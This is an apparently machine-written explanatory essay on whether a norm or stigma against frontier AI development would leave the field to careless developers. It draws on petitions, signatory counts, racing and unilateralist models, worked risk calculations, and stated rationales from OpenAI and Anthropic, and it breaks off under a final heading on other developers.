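# Whether a norm against frontier AI development would leave the field to reckless developers

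## What the norm would ask, and who might ignore it

Frontier AI development means building general-purpose AI systems that match or exceed the best existing ones. About ten companies, most of them in the United States and China, do this work or are close behind. Many of them aim to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Some scientists, campaigners and company employees fear that people could lose control of such systems and, at worst, go extinct. Some of them want frontier AI development to become shameful, as building biological weapons is.

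Supporters want a norm against frontier AI development, meaning a shared expectation that decent people and organisations won't do it. People uphold a norm by approving of those who follow it and disapproving of those who break it, with or without a law. The disgrace attached to breaking it is called stigma. One objection is that only careful developers, those that would accept more delay and cost to lower the risk of catastrophe, would heed the norm, while careless ones would carry on and take the lead. The strength of this objection depends partly on what the norm would forbid and who would feel the stigma.

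### Ban, halt or disgrace

The narrowest proposals concern only superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and under control, and until the public strongly supports it. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, launched the statement on 22 October 2025, the day Bloomberg published *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025).

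Ordinary AI products fall outside this prohibition, and so does a good deal of frontier work. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a signer, who said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. A company could train a stronger model every few months without breaking any rule until somebody judged that it had crossed the line into superintelligence. That line is unclear, because Hardin defined superintelligence as AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks, while the preamble to the Statement refers to "essentially all" cognitive tasks. A developer that wanted to continue could exploit this difference.

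The campaigners behind the Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026 repeated the demand almost word for word. According to *Say No To Reckless AI*, they also oppose designing AI systems that can improve themselves autonomously. That clause could restrict the leading companies much sooner, because they believe they may be close to automating AI research.

A halt to all frontier training would reach further. In March 2023 the same institute asked every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Open Letters* page records 31,810 signatories, but the labs did not pause. Such a halt would stop every frontier developer on the day it began, whatever its plans for superintelligence, and would be easier to check because the threshold is an existing model.

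The discussion *We need to morally stigmatize anyone associated with building AGI/ASI* takes its title from the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller, who has argued for shaming everyone connected with the work. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI at human level; ASI is artificial superintelligence.) Others who favour stigma would apply it only to people who build frontier systems and not, for example, to an engineer working on self-driving cars.

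Other requests are milder and attach no shame to anyone, and several come from inside the industry. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI development. Team Human's *#TeamHuman*, part of a popular campaign, calls for a global slowdown through international agreements, for which detailed treaty proposals exist. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that on 30 November 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman urged labs to agree on limits to superintelligence and to put safeguards in place before each step up. All of these requests would let a developer keep training until an agreement exists, whereas a norm in the full sense would ask it to stop now.

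### Who has signed

The Statement had more than 15,000 signatories on its launch day, according to the Future of Life Institute's newsletter, and 32,214 when the blogger Zvi wrote about it in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. The Statement's official site shows 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. The Future of Life Institute's list of open letters shows 134,015, and it is unclear why the two totals differ.

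Who signed matters more here than how many did. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) rates the safety practices of nine leading developers and lists signatures from each company.

| Developer | Country | Signers of the Statement found by June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 6 staff, no leaders |
| OpenAI | United States | 4 staff, no leaders |
| Google DeepMind | United States (Google's AI arm, based in London) | 5 staff, no leaders |
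| Meta | United States | None |
| xAI | United States | None |
| Z.ai | China | Chief executive Zhang Peng |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | None |
| DeepSeek | China | None |
| Mistral | France | None |

Moonshot AI, the Chinese maker of Kimi K3, also belongs on any such list, although Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* warned against reading too much into recent Chinese progress. Strictly speaking, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are at the frontier. Zvi (2026) reported in *AI #195* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 were level on one broad index of ability in November. The other developers are followers, which advance partly by using the leaders' published ideas, models or outputs.

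One head of a major developer has signed, and his company is a follower. The staff figures are the same as in the Future of Life Institute's *Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025), compiled seven months earlier, so either no more staff signed in that time or nobody checked again.

The heads of the American companies have signed statements that commit them to less. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* in 2023, which ranks the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war but does not commit signers to any particular action. Amodei also signed *Pacing the Frontier*, as did OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, according to Fortune (2026). Elon Musk of xAI, Hassabis and Amodei have each said that they would go slower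 if they could, or wish they had more time. The post *AI company heads should sign the Superintelligence Statement (by their professed values)* describes it as convenient that they also insist coordination is impossible.

A signature is weak evidence of how someone will act. Musk was not among the Statement's signatories at its launch but had signed the 2023 pause letter, as Dupré pointed out in *Steves Unite*. He founded xAI the same year he signed that letter.

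### How stigma works without a law

The core of Miller's case in *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI* (2023) is that AI companies depend on many people who are free to withdraw their support. Miller expected the harms of everyday AI, such as lost jobs, sexual exploitation and violence, to make the public angry enough to cut off what the industry needs.

AI labs would lose talent first. AI researchers are used to prestige, have little experience of being hated, and could earn a good living in computer games or cybersecurity. If parents, partners and friends came to see the job as evil, Miller argued, most of them might leave. Investors would follow. Many already avoid tobacco, gambling and weapons, and the stigma of an AI lab would spread to its parent corporation, which would eventually have to choose between the lab and its share price. Suppliers of chips, cloud computing,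 banking and legal advice would withdraw next, for fear of guilt by association. The list could also include customers, since a hospital or a school may not want its name next to that of a disgraced firm. Legal bans come last in this account and depend on the earlier steps. Miller's precedents are the bans on chemical weapons after the First World War and on human cloning after the 1990s, which he thinks came fairly easily because the public was already revolted.

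Self-respect doesn't depend on other people watching. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training AI models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned in public. No employer or regulator had forced him out. Fortune (2026) reported that he said AI companies were "gambling with our lives".

Miller's essay is a forecast based on analogies with other stigmatised trades, and in 2023 he took no position on whether a backlash would be good. One commenter on *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI* expected plenty of outrage but doubted that it would be drastic enough, well aimed or globally coordinated. The commenter thought that the anger would start with misuse of narrow AI and that most of the danger lies elsewhere.

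It is hard to direct stigma at the right developers, as a recent case shows. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, written in view of Anthropic's public share offering, accuses the company of using "safety branding" to court investors and employees while racing to build what it warns about. Its signers include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel economist Oliver Hart and Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that wants superintelligence stopped. They also include Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, which has an F in the AI Safety Index, while Anthropic has the highest overall grade. The signers would answer that Anthropic alone sells itself as the safe company and should expect to be judged by that standard, which is a fair reply. But it also means that a developer can reduce its risk of this kind of stigma by never claiming to have scruples.

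### Adverse selection

Economists use the term adverse selection when a price or rule drives out the better participants and leaves the worse ones. In 1970 George Akerlof described this in a market for used cars, where each seller knows whether the car is sound and the buyers do not. If half the cars are worth $10,000 and half are worth $4,000, a buyer will offer about $7,000. At that price the owners of sound cars keep them, so the share of bad cars on sale rises and buyers lower their offers, until only bad cars are left on the market.

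In Akerlof's market, all the sellers face one price, but only the owners of sound cars lose by accepting it. Similarly, a whole industry may face public disapproval that only people with scruples mind, and those are the people it would drive out. Hidden quality causes the harm in Akerlof's market but need not in AI, where outsiders can see at least something of how developers differ.

Miller's own essay gives grounds for this worry. He predicted that researchers "sensitive to social pressure" would leave the field, and he noticed that people in long-stigmatised subjects such as intelligence research have become self-selected for thick skins. He also conceded that a few "anti-ethical investors" might buy AI shares while they were cheap.

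But some of the pressure he described doesn't depend on conscience. A developer with no shame still needs chips and a bank, and if its suppliers refuse to deal with it, its own feelings hardly matter. The more a norm relies on such refusals, the weaker the analogy with Akerlof's cars becomes.

### Where compliance can fail

Compliance with a norm is selective when some of those it addresses follow it and others ignore it. This can happen among researchers, among firms and among states.

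Among researchers, for example, Coxon resigned while his colleagues stayed. By his account, OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake, whereas Anthropic's staff understood the risks well and felt locked in a race.

Firms have so far shown little compliance, selective or otherwise. The AI Safety Index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their systems neared agreed danger thresholds. Anthropic did so by revising its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic and OpenAI now promise to stop, but only if named others stop too. Those others would have to include well-resourced companies in both the United States and China, on identical and verifiable terms. No company has committed to stopping first.

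States matter too, because a government can fund or shelter a firm that people elsewhere condemn. *Pacing the Frontier* reflects this concern when it says that countries as well as companies are under competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

People also ignore a norm for different reasons, and the reason affects what might change their minds. Some doubt the risk. The Index describes Mistral's leaders as playing down the dangers of frontier AI and at times dismissing them. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg sees the danger in control by a few companies and governments, and in Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) he presents widely available "personal superintelligence" as a protection against it. Such people will think it a mistake to disgrace them, so argument or evidence is more likely to change their minds than shame.

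Others accept the risk for money, status, cures for disease, or a say in how the technology turns out. According to the Index, Amodei puts the chance of a catastrophic outcome at roughly 25%, yet his company, Anthropic, continues building. This doesn't fit well with the simple form of the objection, since the Index rates Anthropic the most careful developer. A company can refuse the norm without being careless, and those with the best safety grades have so far refused it along with the rest.

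The remaining group would not feel the norm's social pressure. Disapproval hurts when it comes from people whose good opinion one needs, so an engineer whose employer, investors and friends all admire the work can ignore disapproval from strangers. Political allegiance may affect who belongs to this group. One reader objected that Miller's call for stigma made AI sound like a liberal project, which could lead liberals to embrace it.

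More often people draw the boundary around China, where the evidence is mixed. Zhang Peng's signature and the warnings collected in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) count against the idea that Chinese developers are beyond reach. One of those warnings is that AI could in the long term replace humankind and cause its extinction. But Z.ai has published no safety framework, a policy stating which dangers a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The Index's reviewers also called Z.ai's deference to government guidance "complete passivity". Warnings from senior experts don't settle whether a young engineer in Beijing would lose a friend or a job offer by working on frontier models, and stigma has to operate at that level.

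## The argument that the careful would stop and the careless would not

The objection packs together several claims, and a reader could accept some of them and reject others. Spelled out, it has seven premises.

1. The first developer to build a sufficiently powerful system will largely settle how dangerous the outcome is for everyone.
2. Developers differ in care, so a catastrophe is more likely if a careless one gets there first.
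3. Without the norm, a careful developer has a good chance of being first.
4. The norm would stop careful developers and leave careless ones working.
5. The careless would take over most of the money, customers and staff that the careful gave up, so the world would gain little time.
6. Neither the extra time nor the absence of careful rivals would make the careless much safer.
7. The departure of the careful would do little to bring about a rule that binds everyone.

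If all this is true, the norm would raise the risk of catastrophe.

The argument assumes only that careful developers are safer than careless ones, not that the careful are safe or the careless wicked. If it is right, a norm that everyone ignored would do no harm and one that everyone obeyed might do a great deal of good, but one that partly succeeded would be worse than none. The resignations and pledges that campaigners count as progress would then be doing harm.

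The argument works only if all seven premises are at least roughly true, so a supporter of the norm can defeat it by showing that one is badly wrong. This would be a bigger advantage if the premises were independent, but they tend to be true or false together. For instance, developers who dismiss the risk would probably both ignore the stigma and waste any extra time.

### From geoengineering to AI

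Climate researchers made a version of this argument in the late 2000s, before AI companies did. They were discussing geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet, for example by putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. In *On the Regulation of Geo-engineering*, David Victor (2008) argued that treaties would probably fail to restrain geoengineers, because the main countries have different interests, any of them can stay out of an inconvenient treaty, and one or a few nations could cool the planet without help from the rest. Victor still wanted norms, but thought they should develop from the bottom up, through open research and perhaps trial deployments, so that governments would come to see that binding themselves was in their interest.

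Environmentalists worried that geoengineering research would weaken efforts to cut emissions, and leaned towards a categorical prohibition. In *The Geoengineering Option*, Victor, Morgan and colleagues (2009) replied that a taboo would obstruct research the world might need, and that a formal ban was "unlikely to stop determined rogues". They expected rogues mostly because the cheapest schemes might cost as little as a few billion dollars, which they put at one percent or less of the cost of deep cuts in emissions. One sufficiently desperate government could go ahead, and so could a rich individual or a company. The start-up Make Sunsets has since released sulphur dioxide from balloons, on a tiny scale.

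Just Security, an online law and policy journal, has published an article raising the same worry about a moratorium on solar geoengineering. Joining a moratorium is voluntary, so states that want to keep the option of deployment would hold out for weak terms. If the terms were strong, those states might not sign, or might sign and not comply. The states, funders and scientists already inclined to behave responsibly could end up as the only ones constrained, and they would find the moratorium hard to undo.

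The comparison with AI is useful but imperfect. Almost any advanced country could afford geoengineering, whereas frontier AI development needs scarce chips, large data centres and specialised staff, which gives outsiders more places to apply pressure. Victor and colleagues feared that responsible countries would be ignorant when a rogue acted, while the fear with AI is that careful developers would lose a race. Nobody gains much by being the first to dim the sun. A scientist can also study reflective particles without cooling the planet, but a company that studies frontier models by training them is doing what the norm forbids.

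METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) applied the worry to AI. METR tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In September 2023, when it was still called ARC Evals, it was urging developers to adopt safety policies in which each would name the abilities it could not yet handle safely and promise to pause if its models came too close to them. METR warned that such promises might fail to reduce risk, or even increase it, if cautious developers slowed down while incautious ones moved as fast as they could.

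METR proposed that careful developers still commit to limits, but with an escape clause. A developer could keep scaling up its models past its own limits if it believed other developers posed an unacceptably high risk and it had exhausted every other way of preventing that risk, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would have to tell its employees, its board and the state authorities that it was using the clause and that its own work was no longer safe. It would also have to keep working with governments on immediate limits for all developers, itself included.

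This clause protects a careful developer from falling behind, but it releases the developer from its promise in the situation where keeping it would harm the developer most. If several companies each judge the others to be the dangerous ones, all of them can invoke the clause and none will stop. The admission that METR wanted would discourage this, since few boards would want to tell a government that their product might cause an immediate catastrophe. Anthropic also addressed the worry about falling behind when it rewrote its policy in 2026 to make a pause depend on rivals.

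METR was writing about promises that companies make to themselves, but the same mechanism would apply to a norm that came from outside. METR thanked Holden Karnofsky for help with the framing and language of its proposal, so its warning and his later version of the argument are not independent.

### Karnofsky's thought experiment

Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, and sat on OpenAI's board for four years. He set out his view at length in July 2025 in *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview with Rob Wiblin. He had joined Anthropic about six months earlier, and much of his work there was on the company's safety framework.

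Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and one of its founders. Wiblin put the family's stake in the company in the tens of millions of dollars, possibly the hundreds of millions. Karnofsky called the concern about bias "totally legitimate" and said he did not expect people to trust him. He had disclosed the marriage in *We're not ready* (2023), before he worked at Anthropic, along with a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife. The interviewer was not fully independent either, because Open Philanthropy was the largest donor to 80,000 Hours, as Wiblin said at the start.

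Wiblin asked what would happen if Anthropic dropped out of the race. Karnofsky replied with a more extreme case, in which everyone in the world who thinks AI is extremely dangerous and wants much slower development stays away from AI companies and from any work that makes AI more capable. He expected "a slight slowing down, but not a large slowing down", because other players would take the investment and much of the talent. Progress would slow by roughly the amount that the skilled people who left had contributed. He would welcome the delay by itself, but thought the whole change would be for the worse.

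The argument depends on replaceability, the extent to which others would do the work that one person or firm declines. Karnofsky thinks replaceability is high now and used to be somewhat lower. Wiblin suggested that in 2019 or 2021, when a few companies led the field and their leaders were all fairly worried, restraint by one might have led the others to hold back too. Karnofsky agreed that an exit ten years ago would have slowed development more than one would now, but he thought the effect would still have been moderate and that people would have done little with the extra time. He thinks a month of delay is worth more today because there is more useful safety work to do.

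Karnofsky gave no number for the slowdown and no calculation of the net effect. His estimate of "slight" rests on his sense of what people across the industry believe. His ties to Anthropic matter most here, because readers have to trust his judgment instead of checking a calculation. He is well placed to judge what people in the industry believe, but he also has strong reasons to reach the answer he did.

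Karnofsky's thought experiment also removes a somewhat different group from the one a norm would affect. It removes everyone who shares his beliefs, but some of those people might stay in the field despite the stigma. The stigma would also affect people who have no fear of AI but dislike being unpopular, or whose bank or chip supplier dislikes being unpopular. The thought experiment therefore tests a norm that works only through the conscience of people who are already worried.

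#### Why he says it is not a prisoner's dilemma

Many people who fear AI think of the race as a prisoner's dilemma, where each of two players does better by racing, whatever the other does, yet both would prefer that neither raced. On this view, every company would like to slow down but would be worse off doing so alone. A company that races therefore contributes to the problem, much like a person who litters because everyone else does.

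Karnofsky accepts that moral reasoning for littering but denies that it applies to AI. He said too many developers don't want to slow down even if everybody else does. Some don't believe in the risk. Others may know about it and think a 10% chance of building the most successful business in history is worth a 10% chance of destroying the world. If Anthropic announced it was stopping, they would be delighted, because their odds of winning would improve and they could recruit anyone who wanted to stay at the frontier.

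Game theorists call a situation a deadlock when both players would rather race together than stop together. A trustworthy agreement solves a prisoner's dilemma because everyone wants what it offers. Players in a deadlock don't want what it offers, so however well it is drafted, they will stop only if they are forced to or change their minds.

Karnofsky also considered an argument for stopping based on some philosophers' view that a person should choose as if also choosing for everyone who reasons similarly. If all AI developers reasoned alike, one developer's decision to quit would be good evidence that the others would quit too. Karnofsky sees very little correlation between his choice and other developers' choices. He compared the situation to meeting tigers in the wilderness, where a person who fights back isn't breaking an agreement with the tigers.

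Wiblin's best reply was that executives may be more frightened than they admit, and would gladly slow down together if they could keep their relative positions. Karnofsky said he would be very surprised, and embarrassed, if that turned out to be true of Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg or the people building AI in China.

Musk's wish for a slower pace or more time, the signature of Z.ai's chief executive and the call for limits from OpenAI's leaders all count somewhat against Karnofsky, though Zuckerberg still fits his description. Statements are easy to make, and all these companies have kept building. But they would also keep building in a prisoner's dilemma, so we can't infer from the fact that nobody has stopped whether they are in one. Nobody has yet made an enforceable offer to stop together, which would be a much better test.

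Even if Karnofsky is right, his argument counts only against careful developers leaving the field while others stay. He told Wiblin that if everyone thought as he did, the world would probably pause AI development, and that he hoped the people campaigning for a strict international regime would succeed.

### How much safer the careless would have to become

Nobody has measured the quantities that determine whether a short delay can make up for a worse leader, but a calculation with invented numbers can show which ones matter.

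Let *w* be the chance that a careful developer is first to build a dangerously powerful system. Let *a* be the risk of catastrophe if a careful developer is first, and *b* the risk if a careless one is. Without the norm, the overall risk is

*wa* + (1 − *w*)*b*.

If *w* = 0.6, *a* = 0.10 and *b* = 0.20, the careful are slightly more likely than not to win, and a win by them is half as dangerous as a win by the careless. The risk is then 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.14.

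If only the careful obey the norm, a careless developer is certain to be first, and the risk rises to 0.20. The norm could still lower the overall risk if the departure of the careful makes the careless less dangerous. It might do so by giving researchers and governments more time, or by weakening race pressure, which is the push to cut safety work because a rival is close. The risk from the careless would have to fall from 0.20 to below 0.14. In general, *b* must fall by more than *w*(*b* − *a*), which here is 0.06, or nearly a third of *b*. A slight slowdown probably would not reduce the risk that much.

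The answer changes sharply if careful developers are only a little better than careless ones. With *a* = 0.18, the risk without the norm is 0.188, and *b* has to fall by only 0.012, or about 6 percent. A modest delay might be enough. The case against the norm therefore depends more on how much safer careful developers are than on whether they are safer at all, which most people would grant.

The size of the careful developers' lead also matters, because the more likely they are to be first, the more they give up by leaving. If their chance of being first were only 30%, the threshold would drop from 0.06 to 0.03.

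So far the calculation has assumed that the norm never spreads. Suppose instead that there is a chance *q* that it ends up binding everyone and cuts the risk to 0.04. This might happen if the departure of respected companies persuaded governments to act. Otherwise only the careful obey, and the risk is 0.20. The expected risk with the norm is

0.04*q* + 0.20(1 − *q*),

which equals the original 0.14 when *q* = 0.375. A supporter who thought the norm had a better than 37.5% chance of becoming universal should favour it, even if exit by the careful did nothing to make the careless safer.

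| Chance a careful developer is first (*w*) | Risk if it is (*a*) | Risk without the norm | Fall in *b* needed if only the careful obey | Break-even chance of binding everyone (*q*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.140 | 0.060 | 37.5% |
| 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.170 | 0.030 | about 19% |
| 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.188 | 0.012 | 7.5% |

In every row *b* starts at 0.20, and a universal norm would cut the risk to 0.04. The last two columns show alternative ways for a norm to break even, and a norm can combine them. In the first row, if careful developers' leaving lowered *b* by 0.03, half the drop needed on its own, the break-even chance of a universal norm would fall from 37.5% to about 23%.

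Developers might also all ignore the norm, which looks realistic given how little they have complied so far. The risk would then stay at 0.14, as if there were no norm. With the numbers in the first row, universal compliance would lower the risk by 0.10 and selective compliance would raise it by 0.06, so the norm is worth trying if universal compliance is at least three-fifths as likely as selective compliance. For example, an 8% chance that everyone complies would slightly outweigh a 12% chance that only the careful do, with an 80% chance that nobody does. The objection that every company would ignore the norm is therefore a reason not to bother with it, but it doesn't show that the norm would do harm.

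The calculation assumes that *b* will either stay the same or fall when careful developers leave. But *b* might rise if careless developers had been copying safety methods from careful ones. The value of *a* can also change, because a careful company in a tight race may be less careful than it would like.

### What the number of racers does

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team starts with a random level of capability between zero and some maximum, then chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The probability of disaster is then 1 − *s*, where *s* is the winner's safety level.

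A team gets 1 if it wins without disaster, 1 − *e* if a rival wins without disaster, and 0 if disaster strikes, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it regards a rival's safe victory as no better than a disaster.

Suppose all the teams can see one another's capability, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by a margin *d*. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the runner-up can win by dropping its own safety to just under *s* − *d*. Its payoff would then be about *s* − *d*, compared with *s*(1 − *e*) if it let the leader win, where *e* is the level of enmity between the teams. The leader can therefore take precautions up to the point where these payoffs are equal, which is *s* = *d*/*e* (or 1, if that is smaller). This limit rises with the size of the lead and falls as enmity grows.

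In this version, extra teams raise the risk because they narrow the gap between the best two. With capability spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average gap is one-third with two teams and one-sixth with five. At full enmity, this raises the average risk of disaster from about 67% to about 83%. These levels are unrealistically high because the model assumes that a team without precautions is certain to cause disaster, so only the direction of the change means much. Extra teams can instead lower the risk if each team knows only its own capability and capability counts for far more than corner-cutting, because the best of many teams is likely to be strong enough to compete while taking full precautions.

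In the model, risk is generally lower with fewer racers, which seems to support the norm, but the effect of an exit depends on which team leaves. Suppose three teams have capabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, at full enmity. The leader is 0.3 ahead, so it takes precautions of 0.3 and the risk is 70%. If the runner-up leaves, the lead doubles and the risk falls to 40%. If the leader leaves, the runner-up takes over with a lead of 0.3, and the risk stays at 70%. The risk also stays at 70% if the last-place team leaves.

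So a careful company just behind a rival could do some good by quitting, while one in front would mostly hand over its place. Anthropic and OpenAI had about equally capable public models in November 2026. If either stopped, the other would lead by its margin over Google, which is larger than its current lead. That lead would shrink if the departing company's engineers and investors moved to the companies behind.

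A deeper difficulty in applying the model to this dispute is that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's teams differ only in capability. They all know that skipping precautions invites disaster, and they all want to avoid it, so any team with a comfortable lead will use it to improve safety. Karnofsky's careless developers would not. A leader who thinks the danger is imaginary has no reason to slow down when a rival disappears, and might use the whole advantage to get further ahead. The more the remaining developers resemble Karnofsky's rather than the teams in the model, the less the exit of careful developers lowers *b*.

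### When one actor is enough

A group can do something most of its members think unwise even when they aren't rivals. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg made this point in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). They considered groups whose members all want the common good, where each can take a step that affects everybody and must judge whether it would be beneficial. One of their examples is geoengineering: twenty nations are able to cool the planet, nineteen decide against it, and the twentieth goes ahead. The curse is that, because judgements vary, the nation that acts is likely to be the one that has most overestimated the benefits.

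If each of *n* actors independently has a chance *p* of going ahead, the chance that all of them hold back is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that at least one acts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If ten actors each have a 10% chance of going ahead, the chance that at least one does is about 65%. This calculation assumes that they decide independently, which overstates the problem for AI companies, since they read the same research and watch one another closely. If all ten always made the same decision, the chance would be only 10%.

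A norm that only careful actors follow may do little to reduce the chance that somebody acts recklessly. Suppose five careful actors each have a 2% chance of doing something reckless and five careless ones each have an 18% chance. The chance that at least one of the ten does so is 66%, and it falls only to 63% if the careful five withdraw. If all ten had the average chance of 10%, the withdrawal of any five would lower the chance that somebody acts from 65% to 41%. In the mixed group, a norm that halved every actor's chance would also lower it to about 41%.

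Selective compliance does almost no good in this example, but it does no harm, whereas in the earlier calculation the departure of the careful developers raised the risk from 0.14 to 0.20. That calculation assumed that the first developer settles the outcome, so a careful winner protects the world from the careless developers behind it. In the unilateralist's curse, no actor can protect the world from the others, and each additional actor adds another chance for something to go wrong.

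The two assumptions can lead to opposite conclusions from the same figures. Suppose that one careful and one careless developer both eventually build the dangerous system, with independent risks of catastrophe of 0.10 and 0.20. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28. If the careful developer stays out, the chance falls to 0.20, so the norm has helped. The objection therefore requires both that developers differ in care and that a careful leader can make the others less dangerous, whether by staying ahead of them permanently, defending against their systems, or giving them methods they would actually use.

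Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg's remedy was for each actor to give weight to what the rest of the group thinks, and to hold back when most of the others would. A norm against frontier AI development is one way to organise that deference, with the usual weakness that the people most willing to defer are the ones who least need to. But the unilateralist's curse applies to careful companies too. A company that keeps developing frontier AI because it thinks the world is safer with it in the lead is relying on its own estimate of how careful it is, and the companies that rate themselves most generously will be the most likely to continue.

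## Reasons developers give for staying at the frontier

Frontier developers have explained for more than a decade why they build something that many of them consider dangerous. They often argue that someone worse would otherwise build it first, but they also give reasons that have little to do with how careful their rivals are.

### OpenAI: "someone other than Google"

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a Manhattan Project for AI, with a nonprofit holding the technology for the world and start-up pay for the people who built it. OpenAI opened that December, and the email became public years later in Musk's lawsuit against the company.

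In his email, Altman doesn't explain what was wrong with Google, which had bought DeepMind in 2014. Later correspondence suggests that OpenAI's founders feared concentrated power at least as much as carelessness. In September 2017, Ilya Sutskever wrote to Musk on behalf of himself and Greg Brockman that they shared Musk's fear of Demis Hassabis creating an "AGI dictatorship". He added that the structure Musk wanted for OpenAI could make Musk the dictator instead. This fear would remain even if all developers took equal care over safety, because others may not want even a careful developer in charge.

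In its Charter of April 2018, OpenAI said it had to be at the cutting edge of AI because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". It also worried that the last stage of development would become a race with no time for precautions, and it promised to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

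OpenAI promised to stop competing with a value-aligned rival that is ahead and to help it instead. This fits the adverse selection argument, since if it matters that a careful developer wins, a less careful one should give way. Conditional commitments usually take effect when rivals stop, whereas this one takes effect when a value-aligned rival is winning. If every developer had made the same promise, and all had agreed on who was careful, they would have ended up working for the front-runner. But OpenAI alone decides whether a rival is value-aligned. The rival also has to be ahead, so nobody has to give way in a tie, when race pressure is likely to be strong. Anthropic has a better safety grade than OpenAI and models about as strong, and the two companies are still competing.

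By February 2023, in *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, Altman was giving reasons that didn't involve a worse rival. He wrote that stopping development forever was neither possible nor desirable because the upside was so great. He also thought an early start might make progress more gradual. If developers wait while chips keep improving, whoever eventually starts can use all the accumulated computing power at once and jump ahead suddenly. OpenAI's own spending on data centres has since weakened this argument, because it adds to the computing power available for such a jump.

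### Anthropic's bet

Anthropic, founded in 2021 by former OpenAI employees, argued in *Core Views on AI Safety* (March 2023) that some dangers might appear only in systems close to human ability, so safety researchers would need to work on the largest models. It also said it had trained the first version of its model Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it.

Anthropic put its case most plainly in January 2026, in the constitution it uses to train Claude. It called its position "a calculated bet" and argued that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others who care less about safety. Anthropic added that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably be developing AI with more caution and less commercial pressure. This is nearly a pure adverse selection argument,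 and it depends entirely on the premise that powerful AI is coming regardless.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, now stresses that a careful company can lower the risk from everyone's models as well as its own. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued that the size of the risk depends on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it, rather than being fixed like the odds of a dice roll. Other companies can copy published safety methods, and responsible practices attract good staff, which gives rivals a reason to match them. Published risk analyses also help governments and the public oversee the industry. He calls this approach a "Race to the Top", and denied that the phrase means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

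Amodei described how this works in hiring. When a candidate accepts a job at Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He wrote that once a few candidates have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He named no companies or practices and gave no numbers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, liked the mechanism but suspected that some candidates praise the practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would give rivals a false idea of the practice's importance.

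The two rationales rest on different assumptions about rival developers. The constitution's argument is strongest if other developers are careless and will stay that way, while the Race to the Top works only if they can improve. Both assumptions could hold for a company that ignores warnings about extinction but hates losing recruits. But a norm might also work on such a company. If it changes a practice because a handful of candidates turned it down over that practice, it should also notice when many refuse to build frontier models at all.

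Amodei admitted that although a leading company can do more to raise its rivals' standards, it also speeds up the whole field. In a footnote, he wrote that the Race to the Top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. As Mowshowitz pointed out, this weakens the case for racing to be first. Anthropic still has a reason to be good enough to attract staff and its rivals' attention, but that may not require having the best model in the world.

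### What the other developers say

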